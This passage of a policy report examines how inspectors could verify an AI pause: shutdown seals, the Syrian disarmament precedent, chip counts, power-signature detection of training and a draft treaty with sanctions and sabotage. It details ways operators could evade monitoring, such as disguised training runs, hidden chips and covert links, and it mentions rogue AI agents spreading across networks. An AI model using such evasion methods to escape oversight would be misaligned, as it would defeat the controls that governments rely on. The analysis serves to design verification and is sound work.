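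A live camera therefore isn't enough if cutting a seal is all it takes to restart. Keeping the racks' cable bundles in another country could add weeks of warning before a restart. Governments could also agree in advance what each would do on the day a seal was broken. Under the safeguards system, by contrast, the board had to meet, debate the country's intentions and agree on a text.

Seals are more useful for reassurance. A government that wants to keep a pause can use them to let outsiders confirm it easily, which gives its rivals less reason to break the pause out of fear. This worked at Yongbyon for as long as North Korea preferred the oil and the promised reactors to more plutonium. Such reassurance may be most of what governments need for a lasting pause that they all want to continue. In an emergency stop, someone has to switch off the machines before a seal is useful.

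### Syria's disarmament timetable

Syria is the best evidence that inspectors can put dangerous equipment out of action quickly. On 21 August 2013, during the civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened to bomb Syria. On 14 September the United States and Russia, Assad's ally, agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The same day Syria submitted its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them.

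On 27 September the Security Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention, set a timetable much shorter than the convention's usual one.

| Step | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin inspections | 1 October 2013 | Team arrived on time |
| Inspect every declared site | 27 October 2013 | 21 of 23 sites inspected |
| Disable all declared production and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | Completed by 31 October |
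| Ship nearly all declared chemicals out of Syria | 5 February 2014 | Last shipment on 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy the chemicals | 30 June 2014 | Completed in January 2016 |

Syria disabled its declared production equipment 47 days after applying to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and 30 days after the inspectors arrived. The advance team had only about 35 people from the OPCW and the UN, and the full mission was planned for about 100. The Syrians did the physical work with cutting torches and angle grinders while inspectors watched and kept records.

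Fighting kept the inspectors away from the last two sites. In November they checked one of them, near Aleppo, by giving Syrian personnel a sealed camera and directing them remotely. They then checked the footage's location and time to confirm where it came from. Inspectors of AI chips could use this method for sites they could not reach, though footage filmed by the owner is weaker evidence than a visit.

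Removing the chemicals took much longer than disabling the machines. Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes, which had to cross a war zone by truck to the port of Latakia. Danish and Norwegian ships collected them, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous at sea. The last container left almost eight months after the production lines were put out of action.

A similar timetable looks physically possible for large AI sites. Crews could remove a site's cable bundles within days, and inspectors could watch several sites at once. It would also make sense at AI sites to disable the machines first and settle later where to store or destroy them, so that the shutdown takes effect while the slower work continues.

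The political conditions would be much harder to repeat. Assad faced a credible threat of air strikes from the United States, and Russia, his protector, wanted him to accept the deal. The state owned all the equipment, so no company could go to court to keep it. Chemical weapons plants had no civilian customers, so giving them up cost the economy almost nothing. AI chips are far more valuable, and nobody could threaten the United States or China in the same way to make them give the chips up, so both would have to want the agreement themselves.

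### What Syria had not declared

The inspectors had been working from Syria's own declaration. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to find out whether it was complete, and Syria soon had to add more facilities, including one for the poison ricin. Over the following decade the team raised 26 issues with the declaration, and 19 were still open when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria had first declared 23 sites, but in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 might have been connected with the programme.

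The attacks continued too. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, which the government denied. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for other attacks with sarin and chlorine, including one with chlorine in Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. Syria had supposedly given up everything it needed to make sarin, so the sarin must have come from material it had kept back or from new production.

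Chlorine was a different problem because nobody had tried to remove it. Water plants and factories need it, and the convention bans its use as a weapon but does not require countries to declare ordinary supplies. Many AI chips would pose the same problem. Under a treaty, inspectors might collect every chip above a certain speed but leave millions of slower ones in offices, universities and gaming computers, where people could still run trained models.

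Shipping out 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was still worthwhile, because the Syrian government could otherwise have used them in a war that lasted another decade. But a small reserve was enough for more sarin attacks. Similarly, a few thousand hidden chips could run many copies of a dangerous model, though they would be far too few for frontier training.

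## What inspectors can check in a data center with today's chips

Inspectors could confirm that a data center's racks were off almost as easily as inspectors in Syria could see that a crew had cut a production line to pieces. Telling what running racks were doing would be much harder. Inspectors might have to answer five questions, listed roughly from easiest to hardest: is the site off, how many chips does it hold, do the connections match what the operator declared, how much computing have the chips done, and did the rules allow that computing?

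Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list dozens of tools for such checks and estimate how soon each could be ready. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and colleagues also work. Scher and Thiergart rate a tool "High" if they know of no major technical obstacle, and "Medium" if it still needs some invention that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year.

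The ratings assume that all the major powers have the kind of political will the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. A "High" rating therefore means that engineers could do the job if governments let them in, which governments may not do.

| Question | Main tools | How they can err | Rating and time needed |
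|---|---|---|---|
| Is the site off? | Power meters, heat images, visits | They miss a power source or a small load | High, under 1 year |
| How many chips are there? | Counts, registers, cameras, monitored exits | The operator shows dummies or keeps chips elsewhere | High, under 1 year for counts and under 2 for exits |
| Do the connections match the declaration? | Checks of cables and switches, limits on network speed | There is a hidden link, or training methods improve | High, 1–2 years |
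| How much computing was done? | Energy readings, logs, repeating samples of the work | Efficiency is uncertain, or the logs are false | Medium, under 1 year for accounting and 1–5 for repeating work |
| Did the rules allow it? | Power signatures, code review | The operator disguises the work or limits access | Signatures: High, under 2 years. Code review: Medium, 1–2 years |

### Ten running racks among a thousand

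The simplest case is a data center with no electricity from any source. Scher and Thiergart also think outsiders could confirm this with meters and perhaps heat images. In a partial shutdown, the operator would unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors would check them in person or by camera. This check is easiest if the chips are out of their racks, for example stacked on a table, because they cannot run without power, cooling and network links.

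A hall that is supposed to be off but has a few racks running is more difficult. Suppose it contains 1,000 racks, of which 10 are secretly on, and inspectors open n racks chosen at random. The chance that they miss all ten is about:

(1 − n ÷ 1,000)^10

If 10 of a data center's 1,000 racks are running, inspectors must open about 260 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10. They would need to open only 29 if 100 racks were running, but 950 if just one were.

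The calculation assumes that every rack is equally likely to be chosen, that inspectors always recognise a running rack, and that the same ten racks run throughout the visit. The last assumption is the weakest, because an operator who sees inspectors coming can switch off a rack before they open it. To prevent this, inspectors would have to arrive without warning and keep the staff away from the controls.

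A power meter could detect the same ten racks immediately. At 120 kW each, like the Nvidia racks in the seizure example, they draw 1.2 MW. If all the racks are supposed to be off, a meter on cables that feed only the racks should read almost zero, so 1.2 MW would be obvious. If the meter is on the building's main supply, other equipment could mask the load. If the other 990 racks are allowed to run, they may draw 119 MW, and normal changes in their workload could easily hide another 1%.

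Meters are therefore much better at checking a complete shutdown than a partial one. When everything is off, random checks can still find problems that a meter cannot, such as dummy servers. The arithmetic is the same for ten fakes among 1,000 racks.

### Counting the chips

To count chips, governments would declare their AI data centers and register the chips in each one. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the registered chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the catalogue, published in March 2026, describes these visits as possible almost immediately with current technology.

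Prosecutors' account of the hair dryer and the Super Micro serial numbers suggests that the labels would not prove much. A secret key inside each chip would be harder to copy than a label. Many AI chips already have one, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys on existing chips would withstand a government that had physical possession of the chips. Inspectors would probably have to turn on a sample of the servers, as anyone receiving seized chips would.

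After the first count, inspectors would mainly need to know whether chips were entering or leaving. They could install their own cameras and watch everything that passed through a few gates. The START nuclear arms treaty provided for similar monitoring.

Inspectors can also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's 2022-generation H100 chips need about 130 MW, and 5,000 need about 6 MW. Hiding 5,000 extra chips beside 100,000 declared ones would therefore raise the total by only about 5%, and the operator could say that the declared chips had been busier than usual. The comparison could expose a hall with twice the declared number of chips, but probably not one with 5% too many. It is harder still at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI with other computing.

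### How many inspectors

A rough estimate suggests that visits to the largest sites would not need a huge staff. If two people take 15 minutes to check a rack, four pairs can check 260 racks in about two days. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate from 2023 that around 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. Visiting each of them four times a year would take:

500 sites × 4 visits × 8 people × 2 days = 32,000 working days

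If each inspector spent 150 days a year at data centers, the inspections would take about 210 people, plus managers and analysts. Many of the 500 sites have few or no AI chips, but companies have built many new sites since 2023.

Lowering the inspection threshold to 1 MW, enough power for roughly a thousand H100s, would bring in thousands or tens of thousands of data centers. Recruiting inspectors could also be difficult, because many of the people who best understand these machines work for the companies that would be inspected. It would therefore help to move AI chips into a small number of declared data centers. The chips' owners could still use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

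### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could allow some AI work to continue by limiting how fast data moves between groups of chips. In a large training run, chips exchange results that include gradients, which are proposed corrections to the model's weights. A model answering questions needs far less communication, because it may run on a few dozen chips that receive text and send text back.

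Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into pods of about 128 chips. Connections within a pod would stay fast, at more than 400 gigabits a second, but a special switch might limit the connection to the outside to 1 megabit a second. The effect follows from another division:

time for one exchange = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ connection speed

Meta's Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, a full set of gradients is about 6.5 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds to send at 400 gigabits a second and 75 days at 1 megabit a second. A normal training run exchanges gradients many thousands of times. Even if the developer compressed each gradient to a single bit, one exchange at the slower speed would still take nearly five days. But the same slow connection could carry about 31,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second if each takes 32 bits, enough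 for a good deal of text inference.

With the limit, loading a new model into the pod would also take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that occasionally allows a fast connection, such as once every 48 hours. Inspectors could check the switch's position by camera without seeing the code or the weights.

The obvious danger is a hidden link. At 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, one exchange would take 3.6 hours without compression. That is slow, but some methods of distributed training, which spreads a run over distant sites, exchange data much less often. Scher and Thiergart propose putting each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers, although over very fast connections. Further advances in distributed training could force inspectors to lower the limit.

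The limit would also hinder permitted work with images and video, which need more capacity than text. And it wouldn't prevent dangerous work that fits inside a pod. A group of 128 chips could run an existing model or give it some forms of post-training. Limits on connections are therefore best suited to pausing large training runs and would be a poor way to stop a rogue system.

### From electricity to operations

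A total limit on computing requires inspectors to estimate how much work the chips have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six layers of verification, suggests one method:

operations = energy used by the chips × operations per unit of energy

A 2022-generation chip that draws 700 watts and runs at 40% of its peak speed uses about 49 gigawatt-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. At 20% of peak speed and the same power, it would perform half as many operations with that energy. As the proposal acknowledges, a chip's efficiency is related in complicated ways to its power use, temperature and workload. Power drawn by equipment other than AI chips adds to the uncertainty, so the readings should come from the chips' own power supply.

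Even so, energy readings can put an upper limit on how much computation a site did. If the chips at a site used 5 gigawatt-hours in a month, they could not have done more than about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, even at 100% of their rated speed. Inspectors could therefore rule out a run of 10^26 operations that month without reading any code. They would need to know which chips were there and what number format they used, because newer chips and simpler formats get more operations from the same energy.

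A busy site will often have used enough energy for a violation. Its operator would then have to account for the time with logs of what each chip was doing. Inspectors would verify as many entries as they could and check whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator could still pass off some forbidden work as repeated calculations. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a declared run of 10^25 FLOP might really take 1.5 × 10^25.

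The logs might be false, so inspectors could repeat part of the declared work. The operator would hand over the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights from several points in the run. Inspectors would then redo a few short stretches in a second data center and compare the results. A match would be good evidence that the run took place as declared. Inspectors would also want to know that each run began with random weights, since a company could otherwise divide one large run into several that looked small.

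Both sides would have to trust the second data center with some of their most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that setting one up would take one to six years, because each government may suspect that somebody has tampered with the chips. This method would not be ready in time for a pause that had to start soon.

### Telling training from inference

The usual objection to inspecting a running data center is that computation, unlike nuclear work, leaves no physical trace that shows whether the work is permitted or forbidden. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that training and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic.

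A complete shutdown avoids this problem, because nobody has to determine what chips are computing if none of them has power. Scher and Thiergart call this solution trivial and reserve it for emergencies and periods of transition, because AI may support valuable or critical services. It is the best reply to the objection as long as the stop is short. During a long pause, pressure would grow to give hospitals and companies some of their machines back, and inspectors would then have to tell permitted uses from prohibited ones.

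Different kinds of work draw electricity in different patterns, so the objection is also too strong for chips that are still running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two earlier tests. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by a GPU and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on families of models that were new to their software. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the sensors in nine types of GPU and reached 98%.

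Disguises made both methods less reliable. For the hardest disguise, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's test and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, though Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs to at least 98% with a second check. Rahman and Tajdari's method is also less suited to treaty use because its readings come from inside equipment that the operator controls.

Kimpson's own test used a different approach, proposed by Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors get temporary access to a site and record the electrical current while its chips do permitted work. Later they monitor only the current and investigate when it stops resembling the recording, so they don't need examples of every way to disguise forbidden work.

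Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Detection software fitted only to recordings of idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

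These results are impressive for one chip running a small model, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector. If every chip behaved like Kimpson's, with one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a hall of 1,000 racks with 72 chips each would produce about 8,200 false alarms an hour, which is far too many. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which is reasonable because large training runs use many chips together.

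The recording is the weakest point. In one test run where training made up only about 5% of one part of the recording, the detector missed all the hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors can expose some faults by testing the detector with work they know to be training, but that would not have exposed this one. They must therefore be sure what the chips are doing during the recording, which probably requires seeing the code.

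### One meter for a whole site

Probes on every chip would be expensive, and the operator might object to them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training with a single meter for a whole data center. In ordinary training, all the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Meta reported sudden changes of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1.

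The rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a sonar method that tracks drifting signals. In five-minute simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms on 1% of permitted work. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the run, and only one defeated the detector. The strongest version of that method hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

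In 2024, Scher and Thiergart feared that an operator might fool such measurements by making training just 20% slower. If the new figures hold for large models, cheating would instead take roughly two to four times as much computing. This would not stop a determined government, but it would make the run slower or larger and give other methods more time to detect it.

The evidence comes from a simulation of electricity use in which one main job took 90% of the AI power. A secret run that used a small part of a busy site would probably be harder to detect, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off a false alarm. A trial at a working data center, with one team trying to hide training and another trying to find it, would be much more convincing.

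Even a perfect detector would only partly resolve the objection about permitted work. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to look very similar from outside whether it is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. Power readings may help enforce a ban on training, but they are unlikely to show that someone is using a permitted model for an attack.

### Secrets and military sites

Inspectors could learn the most by reading the code, but companies and governments would resist this more than any other method. Scher and Thiergart compare the secrecy that advanced AI code might have in some futures to that of nuclear weapon locations. Counting chips reveals much less, and cameras can film cables without showing screens, so governments would probably accept these checks first.

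If inspectors needed to see code, they might have to live at the site temporarily, with limited contact with their own country. Scher and Thiergart note that the secrets they saw could be out of date within months or a couple of years if AI was advancing quickly. But a successful pause would slow that advance, so the secrets would stay valuable for longer and inspectors might have to stay isolated for longer.

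Interviews need no new technology. An outside body could ask engineers, in a neutral place and with guarantees of their safety, whether they had taken part in forbidden work. Wasil and colleagues suggest holding interviews regularly, because a government could prevent employees from contacting inspectors on their own. Employees may lie or be too frightened to talk, but hiding a large project would require many people to keep the same story for years.

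Military sites are harder to inspect, because a rule that opened every data center above 5 MW to inspection would include some that run a government's classified networks. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military installations and from ordinary computing. Where AI chips already share a site with either, the government could move them to a declared site before inspections began. If it refused, other countries would have to treat every AI chip inside as unverified, and enough unverified chips could make the other inspections pointless.

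### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Inspectors can enter only the data centers they know about. Wasil and colleagues describe several ways governments could search for others without permission. Satellites can photograph new buildings and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show their heat. A surge in AI chip imports to a region, or a series of large payments for equipment, could point to an undeclared project. Electricity records can also help, much as economists have used China's energy use to check whether its reported growth was too high.

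These methods would work best on very large sites. Scher and Thiergart think detection may be effective for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they don't want a treaty to depend on it. It is hard to tell an AI data center from one that stores company files in satellite images. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs only about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips. If distributed training improves enough, a government could use all twenty together for one large training run.

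For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would follow the chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings. In principle, the calculation is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips counted at declared sites

Chip tracking would be most accurate for chips made after monitoring began. Nobody has kept a central record of the millions of older chips, and company sales records do not show what happened to smuggled ones. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill 90 sites of 5,000 chips each.

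Tips from insiders could be the best way to find chips missing from the records. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch helped bring about a $415 million settlement in 2016 and shared $83 million. Someone who exposed a secret government data center would face much greater risks than a bank employee, so Scher and Thiergart suggest also offering asylum and reporting channels that work even under heavy state surveillance.

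## A draft treaty that gathers AI chips and switches off what cannot be checked

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that combines chip counts, inspections and shutdowns. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it that November and designed it for a pause that could last decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely. The treaty could start without governed chips, because owners would have to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors could not check well enough. The researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and they call its numbers best guesses.

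### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other countries. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose rule changes, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues give the two governments this much control because no agreement would work without both. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without the rest of the world, might gain a couple of years.

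Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could own AI chips and use them under supervision, while exporters would normally have to refuse sales to non-members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate its membership. The draft proposes a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors.

The vetoes are a serious weakness. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and if the council approved the visit by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so China or the United States could block a visit to a site on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own satellites, spies and informants to check the other. The draft partly allows for this by requiring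 the technical body to share everything it learns with both governments.

### Limits on training

The draft divides training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

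The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the amount at which President Biden's order required a report. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a limit they expect to be safe with 2025 methods, with some margin in case those methods improve.

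People could keep using existing models. The technical body could also authorise larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. For runs in the middle band, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only approved training techniques. This would give each government a say over the other's medium-sized projects, so an American inspector could delay a Chinese company's new model for commercial reasons and claim to be acting out of caution.

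### Two years on sixteen chips

Groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s could stay outside the system. H100s are Nvidia's 2022 generation of AI chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would be within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it, as would one of the 72-chip racks in the seizure example.

Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because so few chips would take a long time to complete a banned run. They assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed compared with the usual 16 bits, and that they achieve half of their peak speed. Each chip then performs about 10^15 useful operations a second:

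10^24 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. These assumptions favor the developer. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, as in the first section's example, 10^24 FLOP would take about five years.

Better algorithms would not change how long the chips need to perform 10^24 operations, but they would change what those operations can achieve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the 16 chips could match today's 10^24 FLOP model much sooner:

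| Years of progress | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

A few months into the fifth year, the run would fall below 10^22 FLOP and need no approval. By then, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could also produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The trend might slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer large runs to learn from. It might also jump, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

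The draft therefore bans some research as well as training. Researchers could not work on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading a training run over many sites, or on more efficient AI chips. Governments would enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where leading researchers work. That may be feasible for the roughly 5,000 researchers Scher and colleagues count at the top AI companies, but it could miss someone who develops an idea alone, without an employer. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because they think the chip limits would fail without it.

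Someone could also combine several groups of 16 chips. Ten groups in different cities would need only 73 days to perform 10^24 FLOP if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft forbids connecting groups for a joint task, but an enforcer would have to detect the connection.

The limit also gives little protection against existing models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of about a trillion weights at eight bits each. A criminal with a copy of such a model could run it without being inspected.

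### Gathering the chips

Every larger cluster would have to be in a data center that its government had declared to the technical body. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips into a declared site and use them remotely. Governments could consolidate the chips this way without buying them.

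The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find, list and gather all the covered clusters. An appendix on how to do it has a longer timetable:

| Time after the treaty takes effect | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | All those above 16 |

The two schedules conflict for the smallest clusters. A government that followed the appendix would break the treaty after 120 days, so negotiators would have to choose one schedule. The slower one is more plausible because small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

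It makes sense to start with the largest sites because they hold most of the chips. But meeting the first-day deadline depends on governments preparing beforehand, including by finding the sites, training inspectors and making space for chips from elsewhere. Moving chips could still be slow. A crew can empty a hall in two weeks, but the chips need another hall with enough electricity and cooling, and someone may have to build it.

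After the first count, each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors saw them destroyed. Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

### When inspectors cannot tell

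Inspectors would watch declared sites continuously, using combinations of the cameras, power readings, network limits and repeated calculations described in the previous section. If the technical body decided that these methods could not check some hardware well enough, the owner would have to turn it off. Inspectors or approved equipment would then confirm that it stayed off.

Switching off chips that cannot be checked makes the treaty possible with today's hardware. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls inside chips to take two to five more years to develop, though engineers might fit them to existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking the hardware. Until then, owners of the sites that are hardest to monitor might have to leave their chips idle.

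The rule also makes the owner bear the cost of uncertainty. The 100,000-chip site in the seizure example could earn $4.8 million a day in rent, so a 90-day wait for approval would cost its owner about $430 million. The owner would have equally strong reasons to help inspectors find a workable method and to lobby against the treaty. A hospital that rented machines there would also lose the use of them, unless it could move its work to a site that inspectors had already approved.

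Governments could escape the rule more easily than companies. The technical body would decide when hardware had to be switched off, but the United States or China could veto that decision. If one of them refused to switch off a military cluster, the treaty would give the other no peaceful way to compel it.

The draft focuses on training because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to help much in building superintelligence. They warn that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments waited until a finished model was itself dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on finished models, so a limit on new training would not have stopped them.

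### Acting after the harm

Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up" plan is for governments that wait to act until there is an emergency. Once the emergency was over, the plan's monitoring scheme might shut down all AI chips or allow some work that inspectors could check. It would probably have to control inference and post-training much more tightly than the treaty would, because the dangerous model would already exist.

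The emergency part begins with finding the machines running the system, for example through its network addresses. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could slow its spread by checking that new customers are human and are who they claim to be. Stock exchanges and power grids would need safeguards to stop one failure from causing others. If the system has spread to personal computers, the remaining ideas are cutting power to whole areas, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or attacking the infected machines with cyber weapons. Barnett and colleagues do not know whether any of these would work, and the first two would do enormous harm to bystanders.

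They rated the technological readiness of 35 measures in mid-2025. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "Medium" means real-world use needs significant effort, and "Low" means there is no working prototype. They rated 15 measures High, 12 Medium and 8 Low. The table groups the main ones.

| Purpose | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting and monitoring data centers | Gathering chips in declared data centers | Location reporting by the chips |
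| Controlling factories | Spotting new factories, confirming that old ones have shut | Restricting equipment, inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Controlling use | FLOP limits, controls at the data center | Deciding which sites to monitor, chips that can only run models | Controls inside chips or in software, monitoring consumer computers |
| Controlling models and research | Outside tests, whistleblowers, limits on releasing weights, tracking key researchers | Securing weights, banning specific research | Automated auditors, models that nobody can retrain |

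The first two columns contain most of the measures that need no new chips, and the third contains the features of governed chips. One of the low ratings is partly out of date because Nvidia now offers location reporting. Gathering the chips, the treaty's central task, has a middle rating.

The ratings do not cover the emergency measures, so they are little help in judging whether anyone could trace a rogue system within hours. They also leave out law and politics. Governments can inspect a data center with existing tools, but most countries have not yet given inspectors the right to enter one.

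A government that acted late would need lists of chips and sites on the first day of the crisis. Barnett and colleagues therefore want countries to start tracking hardware soon, since every year of delay adds more unrecorded chips. A register would be useful for both a lasting pause and an emergency stop, even if countries never agreed on a treaty.

### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

If a country refused to join the treaty, cheated or left, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time to try them, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls a Protective Action, such as sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing the chips or bombing the data center.

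The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and stop once the danger was over. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. A country that left the treaty could still be attacked. It would have to give a year's notice before leaving and spend that year removing or disabling its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment.

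A country that left the treaty to build more powerful AI would be unlikely to spend a year destroying the means to do so. North Korea gave one day's notice when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties did not stop its weapons programme. The legal basis for force is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack. The promise not to retaliate also would not bind a country that had never joined.

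Under the draft treaty, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. On the draft's assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours and reach 10^26 in 12 days. Other governments might therefore have less than a week after the explanation to agree on a response.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with covert damage to training runs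 and going as far as physical attacks on data centers. This threat is meant to deter every country from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this situation because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly how they would escalate, opening data centers to more scrutiny and building them far from cities. Countries could continue to compete and would cooperate mainly to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

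Deterrence needs no votes, inspectors or common limit on training, but it may not hold AI below any particular level. A country might not know which of its rival's projects would count as a bid for dominance, and the rival might mistake an ordinary data center for one. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the cyberattack itself as a tame technical problem, but they class setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution.

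Sabotage may also come too late, since damage to a data center does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. As past examples, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel, and both countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a Chinese or American data center could start a war between nuclear powers, so each might doubt that the other would carry out its threat to attack.

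The treaty could make such threats more credible by showing everyone where the chips are. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because gathered chips are easier to watch and disable. But a government worried about its own security would see this as a reason to hide some chips.

### The case against the treaty

The most serious practical objection is that a government could hide chips. Under the draft's assumptions, about 3,200 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. They would need roughly 4 megawatts, and there would be far fewer of them than the 10,000 chips that Scher and colleagues think are probably easy to find. They cite estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so a government would not have to divert many. They propose combining sales records, power data, spying and whistleblowers, since one of these may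 reveal what the others miss. This would probably catch a large secret programme that needed many people over several years, but it would be much less reliable against one small site on a military base.

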